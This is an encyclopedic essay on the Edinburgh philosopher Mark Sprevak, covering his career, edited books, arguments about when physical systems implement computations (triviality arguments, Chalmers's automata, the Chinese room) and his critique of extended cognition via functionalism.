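# Mark Sprevak: philosopher of mind and cognitive science at the University of Edinburgh

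## Education, posts and editorial work

Mark Sprevak is a philosopher of mind and cognitive science at the University of Edinburgh. Most of his work concerns the terms psychologists and neuroscientists use to explain thinking. They say that the brain computes, that it represents its surroundings and, more recently, that it predicts sensory input. Sprevak asks what would have to be true for those descriptions to be correct. He has also written at length on extended cognition, the claim that a person's cognitive processes can include objects outside the body, such as a notebook.

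Nearly all of this relates to whether a system can compute regardless of what anyone thinks about it, or whether it only ever computes relative to some observer. Sprevak listed this question as his current interest when he was still a research fellow in Cambridge, in his profile on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public.

A pocket calculator adds, and one natural explanation is that people built it to add and read the lit segments on its display as numerals. Without those people, it is a small box with current running through it. If computing always depends on interpretation in this way, explanations of the mind in terms of computation are in trouble. Nobody reads the states of a brain as a shopkeeper reads a display, and brains were thinking long before neuroscientists tried to read them. An explanation of minds that needs a mind to do the interpreting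 is circular. If computation is objective, as mass and electric charge are, the explanation avoids this problem, but someone then has to say which physical facts make it true that a system is adding rather than doing something else, or nothing at all. The same choice arises for representation.

### Three background ideas

The computational theory of mind holds that thinking consists in computation in the brain, or at least that such computation explains it. This notion of computation goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. The rules respond only to the shapes of the symbols. Similarly, a child doing long addition on paper can learn to write down the 2 and carry the 1 without thinking about what the digits stand for, and still get the right answer. The theory is attractive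 because it shows how a mechanism with no grasp of meaning could move from truths to truths, and so how a physical brain might reason. It claims more than that scientists can simulate a brain on a computer, since they can also simulate a hurricane without implying that hurricanes compute. But it doesn't claim that a brain resembles a laptop, and its defenders disagree about whether the brain's computations involve discrete symbols, networks of simple units or continuously varying quantities.

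Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. On this account, pain is the state that bodily damage tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing, distress and efforts to make it stop. An octopus with a very different nervous system could be in that state, and so could a Martian with no neurons. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that functionalism was designed partly to allow for it, and Sprevak has used the same allowance for Martians to draw an awkward conclusion about notebooks. Functionalism is often combined with the computational theory, because the causes and effects that define a mental state can be understood as steps in a computation. But a functionalist can deny that these causes and effects amount to computation, and someone who thinks the brain computes can deny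 that this settles what pain is.

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. A person who believes a shop is open when it has closed has made a mistake. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but they are not representations in this sense, because a trunk with a missing ring has not made a mistake. Theories of representation therefore have to explain what gives a state its content (what it is about) and what makes error possible. They also have to distinguish kinds of representation. Shea's example is the difference between believing, wanting and seeing something to be so, where the content may be identical. Functionalism offers a way to tell these apart, since a belief that there is coffee in the pot leads to different behaviour from a desire that there be coffee in the pot. Neuroscientists also apply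 the word "represents" well below the level of beliefs, for instance to cells in a rat's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular place, but it is much less obvious what would count as such a cell being wrong.

### Cambridge and Pittsburgh

Sprevak came to these questions through the history and philosophy of science, in which he took an MPhil, a short research master's degree, at Cambridge. His 1999–2000 dissertation was titled *Similarity relations: autism, theories of mind, and the normativity of content* (University of Cambridge, 2019). The normativity of content is the idea that meaning something brings standards of correctness with it, so that someone who means *green* by a word ought to apply it to green things. Sprevak was therefore already working on how a state of mind can be right or wrong a few years before computation became his main subject.

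By 2001–02 he was a doctoral student in the same department. According to the University of Cambridge's annual report for that year, he ran a reading group on the philosophy of language with two fellow students, Axel Gelfert and Christina McLeish. Peter Lipton, then head of the department and best known for his book *Inference to the Best Explanation*, supervised his thesis. The university's *PhD Theses* index gives its title as *Computation in mind and world: a realist account of computation in cognitive science*. A realist about computation holds that there is an objective fact about whether a system computes and what it computes, so the subtitle commits him to one side of the question above.

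The department's report for 2004–05 gives a fair picture of what he was reading and arguing about as he finished. According to the University of Cambridge, he had submitted the thesis, was running the department's Philosophy Workshop and had become Director of Studies for Philosophy at Queens' College. He had published a review, "The Chinese carnival", of a collection of essays on the Chinese room. This is John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent written Chinese answers by following a rulebook; Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In May 2005 Sprevak gave a talk called "Algorithms and the Chinese room" at Sussex and again at Geneva. A conference paper then in press, "The frame problem and the CTM", dealt with a difficulty that first arose in artificial intelligence: how a reasoner can tell which of its many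 beliefs a given change leaves untouched, without checking them all. ("CTM" is the computational theory of mind.)

He received the PhD in February 2006, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Mark Sprevak* (2009). The University of Cambridge lists him under 2005 in its record of where former doctoral students went, presumably because he submitted his thesis that year.

By then he had already taken up a Junior Research Fellowship at King's College, Cambridge, which he began in October 2005. This is a fixed-term post that leaves a young academic mostly free to do research. He then held a Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship, also at King's, funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. In the autumn of 2009 he was a visiting fellow at Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science. His project there, "Real Computation: An analysis of the notion of computation in cognitive science",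 was on much the same subject as his thesis.

By then, Pittsburgh described his research as two projects, one on whether computations are, or can be, objective features of the world, and the other on extended cognition. He had two papers on extended cognition about to appear, one in *The Journal of Philosophy* and one in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*. The two projects are related. If mental processes are computations, then whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind depends partly on what it takes to be part of a computation. Functionalism also bears on both projects.

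### Edinburgh

Sprevak has worked at the University of Edinburgh since 2011. He was also an academic visitor at Notre Dame and in Florence, according to Dartmouth College's profile *Mark Sprevak*, which accompanied his stay there from 3 to 27 April 2019.

Sprevak directed undergraduate teaching in philosophy at Edinburgh from 2012 and was also deputy head of the subject area from 2013, leaving both posts in 2015. By 2019 he was Deputy Director for Research and Director of Knowledge Exchange and Impact for the School of Philosophy, Psychology and Language Sciences. "Knowledge exchange" is British universities' term for work with people and organisations outside academia. Sprevak's work in this area included public events on mind perception (how people come to treat something as having a mind) and on the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to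 tell which is which. From 2014 to 2018 he was a co-investigator on "A History of Distributed Cognition", a publicly funded project with scholars from the humanities.

Sprevak is a Senior Lecturer, a permanent grade below professor in the British system. He held this rank when he visited Dartmouth in 2019, and the University of Edinburgh still listed it on its *Mark Sprevak* page in April 2026 and on its research portal in June 2026.

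Sprevak is one of the organisers of the Mind Network, which holds regular meetings for philosophers of mind and cognitive science in Britain. He has also taught on "Philosophy and the Sciences", a free online course from Edinburgh. He co-wrote two chapters of the accompanying book, *Philosophy and the Sciences for Everyone* (2014), edited by the Edinburgh philosopher of science Michela Massimi. He wrote "From Intelligent Machines to the Human Brain" with the computational neuroscientist Peggy Seriès, and "What is Consciousness?" with the psychologist David Carmel. The two chapters are probably the easiest introduction to his subject for a reader with no background.

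### Edited works

Four collections account for most of his editorial work, and three of the four are directly about computation.

The first was a 2010 issue of *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* on computation and cognitive science, which Sprevak edited alone. Cognitive scientists use the notion of computation constantly but seldom define it, and the contributors disagreed about what it is. Kenneth Aizawa argued that cognitive scientists mean several different things by "computation", and that Turing's notion is only one of them. Oron Shagrir proposed that some brain systems compute by modelling, in that relations among their internal states mirror relations among the things they track. Frances Egan argued that a computational theory specifies a mathematical function, and that describing what the states are about is a gloss on the theory. Sprevak's own article argues against Egan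 and defends what he calls the received view, that all computation involves representation. If he is right, the two halves of his question cannot be answered separately, because computation could not be objective if representation depended on an observer.

*New Waves in Philosophy of Mind* (2014) ranges more widely. It belongs to a Palgrave Macmillan series that gave younger philosophers in each field a volume for new work. Sprevak edited it with Jesper Kallestrup, an Edinburgh colleague. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Personal Chair*, Kallestrup was head of philosophy there from 2011 to 2013, during Sprevak's first years at the university. They also wrote a chapter together, "Entangled Externalisms". Externalism is a family of views on which facts about a person's mind depend partly on things outside the head. One version concerns what thoughts are about, another where thinking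 takes place, and philosophers have usually discussed them separately.

*The Turing Guide* (Oxford University Press, 2017) is for general readers. Its 42 chapters cover Turing's life, wartime codebreaking, early computer design, mathematics, late work on how biological patterns form, and writing on machine intelligence. Sprevak put the book together with Jack Copeland, a philosopher who has written extensively on Turing, Jonathan Bowen, a computer scientist, and Robin Wilson, a mathematician and historian of mathematics. Sprevak also wrote a chapter on Turing's model of the mind. His bibliography on the Swiss philosophy site Philosophie.ch includes a 2018 chapter by Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak on the relation between computation and physics.

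*The Routledge Handbook of the Computational Mind* has the widest scope of the four and is the closest to his own research. He edited it with Matteo Colombo, a philosopher at Tilburg University who then also held a research fellowship at the psychiatric clinic of the Charité hospital in Berlin. Alibris's profile of Sprevak dates the handbook to 2018, while Philosophie.ch gives 2019. Its 35 chapters are in four parts, which cover the history and prospects of computational approaches to the mind, types of computing, the foundations of the approach and challenges to it, and its applications to particular mental capacities. This breadth is useful because an objection to the idea that the brain runs a program over symbols may not apply to the idea that it is a network of simple units, and a reader who knows only one kind of model can easily miss this. Sprevak's own chapter, on triviality arguments,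 is in the part on foundations.

The Portobello Bookshop's profile of Sprevak lists a book of his own, *The Computational Mind*, as forthcoming from Routledge. The university's research portal dates the book to 2017 and names Taylor & Francis, Routledge's parent company, as the publisher. In June 2026 the portal still listed it as "Accepted/In press". For now, his account of computation is spread across his thesis and papers.

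## When does a physical system compute?

A program is a set of rules that someone could write down without building anything. Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system, such as a laptop, that carries it out. To ask whether the brain computes is to ask whether it implements some computation. Sprevak's papers on computation are mostly about what implementation requires.

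### The mapping account

The simplest theory is that a system implements a computation when its physical changes follow the same pattern as the computation's steps. Philosophers usually state this for finite state automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, puts the mapping account in two clauses. A physical system P implements an automaton M when:

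1. there is a function f from the states of P to the states of M, and
2. whenever P is in a state p1 with f(p1) = m1, and M's table leads from m1 to m2, P goes into a state p2 with f(p2) = m2.

The account is attractive because, if it were right, computation would be objective and the theory of mind could use it without circularity. As Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, the account mentions no observer. Such a function either exists or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks or wants.

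Suppose an object passes through three physical states, p1, p2 and p3, during one minute, while an automaton runs through A, B, A. If we match p1 and p3 to A, and p2 to B, the object moves from a state matched to A to one matched to B and back to one matched to A. So for that minute it "implements" the automaton. The example puts no condition on what the object is, so it could be a stone warming on a windowsill.

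The choice of automaton didn't matter either. If an object goes through a thousand different states and an automaton takes a thousand steps, f can match the first physical state to the automaton's first state, the second to its second, and so on. This fails only if the object returns to an earlier physical state when the automaton is in a different state than it was before, because f can't match one physical state to both A and B. That can't happen if the object never exactly repeats a physical state.

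Sprevak notes that legitimate physical states can have the form "p1 or p3", so this form is no reason to deny that "p1 or p3" is a genuine physical state. Many different arrangements of particles give a rock the same net electric charge, and engineers count many different patterns of signals in a PC as the same state.

A better objection is that the match covers only what actually happened. A calculator that is used once, to add 2 and 3, and then thrown away was still an adder, partly because it would have shown 9 if its owner had typed 4 and 5. The stone's match doesn't extend to other inputs or starting states, and one extra photon might have put the stone into a state that f doesn't cover. The obvious repair is to require that the match also hold for states and inputs that did not occur. For a while many philosophers thought this was enough.

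### Four triviality arguments

A triviality argument is meant to show that, on a given theory of implementation, almost any object carries out almost any computation. In his chapter in the Routledge handbook, Sprevak examines four such arguments, whose conclusions vary considerably in strength.

The earliest comes from the Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, whose example is a bucket of water standing in the sun (cited by Shagrir in *Computation, implementation, cognition*). At a small enough scale the water is full of activity, and for a short time that activity might happen to have the organisation of a human mind. Even this possibility is uncomfortable for a functionalist who thinks that anything with the right organisation has a mind.

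Searle's target is wider. He compares a desktop computer running Microsoft Word with the brick wall behind it. The wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all of them moving, and Searle thinks some pattern in their motion almost certainly has the same structure as the computer's electrical activity. If so, the wall is running Word, and any sufficiently complex object is running any program. Sprevak observes that one could reasonably ask Searle to show the pattern exists. The argument also doesn't apply to small and simple objects.

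Hilary Putnam closed both gaps in 1988 with a rigorous version of the windowsill example. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), no other philosopher had done more to establish the computational version of functionalism, so he was attacking his own earlier view. Putnam considers a rock that is open to outside influences such as gravity and radiation. He argues that some of these influences act as clocks, which keep the rock from ever returning to exactly the same microscopic state. Suppose the rock's history is divided into four periods, and the ranges of states it occupies in them are called r1, r2, r3 and r4. The rock then alternates between "r1 or r3" and "r2 or r4", which matches an automaton that runs A, B, A, B. The theorem, as quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), covers every ordinary open system, every finite automaton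 without input and output, and any number of steps in any interval of time.

Putnam's match still covers only the rock's actual history. The philosopher David Chalmers at first thought this weakness was fatal. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he maintains that Putnam's argument fails, but he also constructs a stronger one that avoids the weakness. The stronger argument requires an object with a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it starts.

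Suppose an automaton's table leads from A to B, from B to A, and from C to B. If it starts in A, it never reaches C, so a match to its actual run leaves C out. If [2, 1] means "clock at 2, dial at 1", we can match [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B and [3, 1] to A. We can then use the dial's second position to include C, by matching [1, 2] to C, [2, 2] to B and [3, 2] to A. The dial was in fact at 1, but if it had been at 2, the object would have run C, B, A, as the table requires. The match now holds for states that never occurred, and it is reliable because the clock is. Almost anything has a clock and a dial in this sense, and Chalmers suggests putting a wristwatch inside any object that lacks them.

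A theory of implementation can use inputs and outputs to rule out some systems, but only if it specifies their physical type. For example, a wall isn't a word processor because it takes no keystrokes. Even then, a similar construction shows that any system with the right input-output behaviour, plus a dial and a component that records its inputs, implements every automaton with that behaviour. This is a problem for psychologists, because two theories of mental arithmetic may predict all the same answers and differ only about how people reach them.

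Sprevak concludes in the chapter that the four arguments differ in strength but together refute the mapping account, and that subtler theories defeat them only by accepting other drawbacks. Anyone who counts only systems with a biological or designed function, for instance, has to explain what functions are, and may have to deny that an accidental duplicate of a laptop computes. Sprevak uses the arguments to measure such drawbacks. He tentatively suggests that pluralism, on which no single theory of implementation has to cover every case, may keep them smallest. The obvious worry is that pluralism makes "the brain computes" mean different things in different sciences, but cognitive scientists may face this problem anyway, since Aizawa thinks they already use the word in several ways.

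The mapping account still has defenders, including Paul Schweizer, who accepts it without extra conditions. In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (2019), he says that most defenders of the computational theory of mind respond to the arguments by restricting what counts as implementation, which he thinks is the wrong response. Walls have minds only if running the right computation is enough for having a mind, and Schweizer denies that it is. This avoids the conclusion that walls think, but I doubt it is enough to rescue explanation in cognitive science, and Sprevak considers the threat to explanation much more important. If a brain implements every program, the fact that it implements a particular one can't by itself explain why people recognise faces, so the content of the explanation has to come from something else.

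Curtis-Trudel argues that even if every system implements every computation, claims of implementation needn't be trivial, because people make them relative to some way of regarding the system. Someone who asks whether a laptop is running Word already has its electrical states in mind, and relative to those the answer could easily be no. This is a good account of how engineers talk. The brain is a harder case, because there it matters a great deal what makes one way of regarding the system the right one. If that depends on the interests of neuroscientists, then the explanation of minds depends on minds.

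### Three complaints against Chalmers

Chalmers's own remedy was to change the kind of machine. In his combinatorial state automaton, the state is a list of sub-states, [S1, S2, … Sn], and the table gives each sub-state's next value as a function of the whole list and the inputs. A physical system implements such a machine only if it divides into parts that correspond to the items on the list, with the right causal relations among them. The hope is that this requirement excludes rocks but not brains, which plausibly have enough structure to meet it.

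Sprevak judges this theory against three requirements. A theory of implementation should be clear, block the triviality arguments, and give cognitive science naturalistic foundations, meaning that it explains implementation without mentioning anyone's beliefs or interests. He thinks any two are fairly easy to satisfy if one gives up the third. For example, if which matches count depends on human interests, the theory can be clear and block the triviality arguments, but it is no longer naturalistic.

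Sprevak first objects that the theory isn't general enough. Chalmers holds that any other kind of computer can be redescribed as a combinatorial automaton. Sprevak agrees that this will usually preserve which outputs follow from which inputs, but he argues that it loses the method the computer uses to get from one to the other. A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and its control states in a head, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 it has to pass over every square between. In the automaton, head and tape become entries on one list, and any entry can affect any other in a single step. Labels on the entries could restore the difference, but quantum computers, enzymatic computers and the models psychologists use would each need their own labels, often incompatible ones, and the labels would then supply most of the description of how each system computes.

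The second complaint is that the theory relies on a mapping between physical and mathematical states, and nobody has explained what that relation is. It seems to require that mathematical objects exist, which many philosophers deny, and if the relation depended on minds, implementation would too. This seems to me the weakest of the three complaints, since measuring a temperature relies on the same kind of mapping. Sprevak anticipates this reply and answers that Chalmers and Searle themselves keep representation out of the theory of computation because of equally general worries about it, so they can't dismiss this one.

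The third and most damaging complaint is that switching to lists of sub-states does not block the triviality arguments. Any list can be coded as a single number, for instance by using its entries as exponents of successive primes, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. This coding loses no information and turns the combinatorial automaton into an ordinary one, which Chalmers admits is trivial to implement. Blocking the arguments therefore requires a further condition that each sub-state correspond to an independent part of the physical system. Chalmers suggests that "independent" means occupying a separate region of space.

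Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because a machine could store several sub-states in the same place as vibrations of different frequencies, just as radio stations share the same air. They aren't sufficient because each region of a rock is an open system, so Putnam's construction applies to it. If we treat the borders between neighbouring regions as their inputs and outputs, the whole rock goes through any sequence of lists we like. Sprevak still thinks the independence condition contains an important insight, but nobody has yet defined independence in a way that excludes rocks while allowing machines that store several sub-states in the same place.

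One could reply that Sprevak asks for too much. Michael Rescorla, in *Computational Implementation*, treats implementation as a primitive concept, one that philosophers can illuminate without defining it in other terms. On his view, a system implements a computational model when the model describes it accurately, and he expects no better definition, just as philosophers have found none for "cause", "person" or "knowledge". Sprevak's 2012 paper resists this kind of reply, arguing that physics has no basic relation of implementation, so if the relation is real it "must really be something else". The two positions are closer than they look, because a concept can resist definition even though purely physical facts settle every case in which it applies. But Rescorla's approach doesn't tell us which facts those are, which is what Sprevak wants to know.

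The triviality problem has since turned up in research on artificial neural networks, where experimenters can inspect and alter every part of the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025), written for a journal issue that Sprevak organised with Francis Fallon, develops Chalmers's idea with modern tools for reasoning about causes. Roughly, on this account, a network implements an algorithm if one can re-divide its activity into new variables, and then group these, so that every intervention on a step of the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the corresponding effect.

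Their example is the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike, in that both pairs are "same" or both are "different". The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and others had earlier found this algorithm in a network trained on the task. It appeared after a simple rotation of the space of the units' activity, though it was not visible in individual units or groups of them.

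The difficulty is deciding which re-divisions to allow. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which Geiger and his co-authors discuss, shows that if every re-division is allowed, a network that solves a task and meets a few mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task that could fit inside it. This closely resembles the old result about input-output behaviour, and it holds even though the theory requires a match for interventions as well as for the actual run. In practice, Sutter's team had great trouble finding the bizarre re-divisions that the theorem guarantees. Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition but set a stricter standard for explanation. They argue that an algorithm explains what a network does when it helps predict how the network will handle new cases, which most of the bizarre matches won't do. I find this persuasive as advice to researchers, but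 it is also a concession to Sprevak, because it means causal structure alone doesn't single out the algorithm that matters.

### Does meaning settle what a system computes?

At the end of the 2012 paper, Sprevak suggests understanding independence partly in terms of what the physical features represent. He had already defended the underlying idea, that all computation involves representation, in his 2010 article on the received view. Dewhurst quotes his explanation that by representation he means only "a basic notion of aboutness or reference", which does not require a thinking agent.

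A simple electronic gate with two inputs and one output shows why one might believe this. Its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

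The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, and OR if it stands for 0. The wiring doesn't determine which reading is right, so if there is a fact about which function the gate computes, it must depend partly on what the voltages stand for. This is also a problem for Egan's view that content is only a gloss, because AND and OR are different mathematical functions. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir raises such cases against her view and says she has yet to explain how she would deal with them.

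In *Individuation Without Representation*, Joe Dewhurst rejects Sprevak's argument, replying that one can identify the digits in a computing mechanism without asking what they represent. If so, the gate performs one computation, which we can describe in two ways. Like Sprevak, Dewhurst wants computation to be objective, and he concludes that anyone who does should give up the received view.

This works well for the simple gate, but less well for a device with three voltage levels whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and in the middle otherwise. The device is an AND gate if low and middle both count as 0, and an OR gate if middle and high both count as 1. The two descriptions differ over which physical states count as the same. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) bases its main argument on systems like this, which implement different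 automata at the same time and in the same physical properties. Actual voltages vary continuously, so even the claim that the device "really" computes a three-valued function depends on something determining where each level begins and ends.

Something other than meaning could determine which computation a device performs. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal to function in the biologist's or engineer's sense of what a part is there to do. If evolution or a designer put the device into a larger system that treats middle and low voltages alike, its function is to act as an AND gate. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Descriptive Strength and the Adequacy of Implementation Claims*, stay closer to the mapping account and grade computational descriptions as weak, robust or strong by how much they require beyond a bare match.

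Two papers from 2026 apply the dispute to consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* accepts Putnam's premise and rejects the view that computational structure alone determines consciousness, because rocks, clouds and the economy could then be conscious. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that this confuses interpretation with implementation. Whether a voltage means "1" is a matter of convention, but whether it switches the next transistor is a physical fact. They hold that any computation relevant to consciousness must consist in causal organisation of this physical kind.

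Ma and Kanai also discuss Sprevak's 2010 argument. They allow what a system computes to depend on its causal relations to the environment, but not on an interpreter's decision. I think this distinction is right, and it shows that Sprevak can be a realist about computation while holding that representation helps to fix what a brain computes, provided that brain states have their content whether or not anyone interprets them. His doctoral thesis defended realism, but by 2012 he was writing that it is "far from obvious" whether realism is true. His later interest in fictionalism about neural representation makes it harder to assume that brain states have content independently of interpretation.

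### The Chinese room

Sprevak's objection to Searle's Chinese room also relies on the difference between what a machine computes and how it does so. Searle intends his thought experiment, in which a person follows a rulebook, to cover every program, including any that scientists might write in the future. He therefore has to assume that the room could run any program.

In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, Sprevak (2007) argues that Searle's assumption that the Chinese room can run any program is false and rests on a misuse of the Church–Turing thesis. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. This concerns which functions are computable, and it doesn't follow that every machine can run every program. A program written for one kind of processor may not run on another, even if both can produce the same results.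 Sprevak concludes that someone could accept Searle's argument about the room and still hold that understanding consists in running a program, as long as the room can't run that program.

This criticism is unusual because Sprevak agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room, as Filipovic (2017) notes in *Chinese room and program identity*. Most critics try to find some, for example in the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. The objection is also limited, because it removes a step from Searle's argument but gives no reason to think that any program produces understanding. It also depends on when two machines count as running the same program. If working through each instruction by hand were always enough to count as running the program, Searle's assumption would hold after all.

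### Is the universe a computer?

The mapping account implies that the universe is a computer, but it implies the same of a doorknob. Sprevak returned to whether the universe is a computer, in a more demanding sense, with Copeland and Shagrir in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (2018). The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed the first thesis, that the physical universe is a computer. The three philosophers reject it, though they allow that a universe could have consisted of nothing but a giant computer.

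The other two theses are about whether a computer could calculate what physical systems do, which is a separate matter, as the example of the simulated hurricane shows. Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, argued that the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic mechanism is computable if there are limits on how fast effects travel and how small the parts can be. He thought he could prove this mathematically from very general assumptions about physics. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that some physical processes are not computable. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak think Gandy's argument fails, and they treat both theses as open empirical hypotheses.

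## Can thinking extend beyond the head?

Defenders of extended cognition believe that some thinking literally happens outside the brain. Sprevak's 2019 entry *Extended Cognition* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions smartphones, sums on paper, counting on one's fingers, and a spouse who remembers one's appointments. Defenders and critics agree that these help people think, but disagree about whether the phone or the paper is itself part of the thinking, as a region of the brain is.

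### Otto's notebook

The best-known case comes from "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark, later Sprevak's colleague at Edinburgh, and David Chalmers, whose theory of implementation Sprevak went on to criticise. Two New Yorkers, Inga and Otto, want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and that his belief was in the notebook.

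They rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. According to this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive inside the head.

Their other main example is a process, rotating shapes in a game like Tetris. A player can turn a shape in imagination, press a button that turns it on the screen, or (in some future version) use a brain implant that performs the same rotation as the computer. They argue that if the implant's work would be cognitive, so is the computer's. Experienced Tetris players already use the button because it is faster than mental rotation, according to research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio cited in Akagi (2009), a master's dissertation at Edinburgh.

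Clark and Chalmers didn't want every useful object to count as part of the mind. They pointed out that Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, that he can easily get at its contents, and that he automatically trusts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were unsure whether to require this.

### From Martians to libraries

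Sprevak's "Extended Cognition and Functionalism" (2009) argues that functionalists who oppose extended cognition are already committed to it, and that functionalism leads to far more extension than Clark and Chalmers wanted.

1. A creature could have mental states even if its body and the details of its psychology were very different from ours.
2. Functionalists should allow for such creatures, so they must describe the roles that define mental states coarsely.
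3. A Martian who stored information as ink marks inside its head, and made new marks to store more, would therefore have memories and beliefs.
4. Otto and his notebook together fill the same coarse role.
5. By parity, it makes no difference that Otto's ink is outside his head.
6. So if functionalism is true, the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs.
7. The same reasoning makes libraries, calculators and unused computer programs part of people's minds.
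8. They obviously aren't, so there is something wrong with functionalism.

Sprevak calls the first premise the Martian intuition. It is broader than the familiar idea that a mind could be made of something other than neurons. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) quotes Sprevak as saying that a Martian might differ from us in how fast its pain fades, how quickly it reacts and how it learns.

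Opponents of extended cognition often appeal to these details. People remember a pair of words better if they make up their own connection between the two, which psychologists call the generation effect. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that a notebook need not show this effect, and that looking something up is therefore a different kind of process from remembering it. On Sprevak's view, a functionalist who builds such details into the definition of memory must say that a Martian without them remembers nothing. Wheeler similarly argues that if psychologists met a person who stored and retrieved information well but showed no generation effect, they would study this as an unusual memory rather than conclude that the person had none.

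In a more extreme case, Sprevak imagines that his desktop computer contains a program for calculating the dates of the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future. He has never run it and doesn't know it is there, though he could find the dates quickly if he looked. A Martian could have the same algorithm in its head as an accidental by-product of its genes, and also never use it or know about it. If the Martian's algorithm is one of its mental processes, then by parity the desktop program is one of Sprevak's. Akagi mentions two more of Sprevak's cases, in which anyone standing in a library would believe everything written in its books and anyone with a graphing calculator would know integral calculus.

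Clark and Chalmers's conditions seem to exclude such cases, since nobody trusts or consults a program they have never heard of. Sprevak replies that many processes inside the head would also fail these conditions. People seldom use the processes behind an outstanding creative act. They have no direct access to the visual system's information about where their eyes are pointing, and they don't automatically endorse what they imagine. The conditions therefore set a higher standard for outside objects than for inner processes, which the parity principle forbids.

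Clark and Chalmers must therefore either accept the libraries as part of the mind or give up the notebook. They could exclude the libraries by defining mental states more finely, but then Rupert's objection would exclude the notebook too. Sprevak takes the libraries as evidence against functionalism, which is meant to answer the question of what makes a system mental. "Perhaps such an answer cannot be given", he writes, in a passage Wadham quotes in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*.

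### Objections to the argument

The calendar program is the easiest case to resist. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, reports Wheeler's reply to the claim that the Martian's version would be a mental process. The Martian intuition is that creatures unlike us could have mental states. It doesn't follow that everything in a Martian's head is mental, just as not everything human brains do is mental, since they also regulate breathing and digestion. Drayson adds that we are more likely to call the Martian's algorithm cognitive if it works closely with the rest of the Martian's thinking. But that would also make it less like a forgotten program on a desktop, and parity applies only to things that function alike. If the desktop program were equally well connected to its owner's thinking, it would no longer be absurd to call it cognitive.

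Sprevak's description keeps the two cases alike, since his Martian neither uses the algorithm nor knows about it. But this makes it doubtful that the algorithm is mental. The library example has the same weakness, because a Martian that searched its inner shelves all day would depend on them in a way that a library visitor doesn't. Sprevak could still ask how much integration a process needs to count as mental. Any threshold has to include the poorly connected processes in ordinary heads, such as the one that keeps track of eye position, and neither Drayson nor Wheeler gives a figure.

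Drayson also thinks that Sprevak misreads Clark and Chalmers's conditions. She says they were describing what is typical of a stored belief, not setting tests for cognition in general, so it doesn't matter that imagination or the visual system would fail them. This answers Sprevak's examples from creativity and vision, but he has others about belief. Wadham reports that Sprevak imagines a creature that runs a quick plausibility check on everything it recalls, and says it would still have beliefs. Drayson also concedes that her reply leaves defenders of extended cognition much to do, because they would need a separate set of conditions for every other kind of mental state.

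Wadham's own objection is to how both Clark and Sprevak use their Martians. Each takes one feature that Inga's memory has and Otto's notebook (or the library) lacks, imagines a Martian that lacks only that feature, and concludes that the feature doesn't matter. This shows at most that no single feature is necessary. Wadham compares this reasoning to insisting that a drumstick is a pen. A pen may have no ink or not look like a pen, but a drumstick lacks too many of the usual features at once. Beliefs normally respond to evidence and are largely involuntary, and a person can't lose access to them by being blinded, as Otto could with his notebook. Something might lack one of these features and still be a belief, but it doesn't follow that it could lack most of them. So Wadham denies that anyone has shown that Otto fills the role of a believer, and the library is further from filling it.

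Sprevak could answer with a single Martian that has all of Otto's peculiarities, including an inner eye that reads the ink. That would meet Wadham's demand, but it would also weaken the argument, because it is much less obvious that this creature has ordinary beliefs. Wadham claims only that whether it has them is still an open question.

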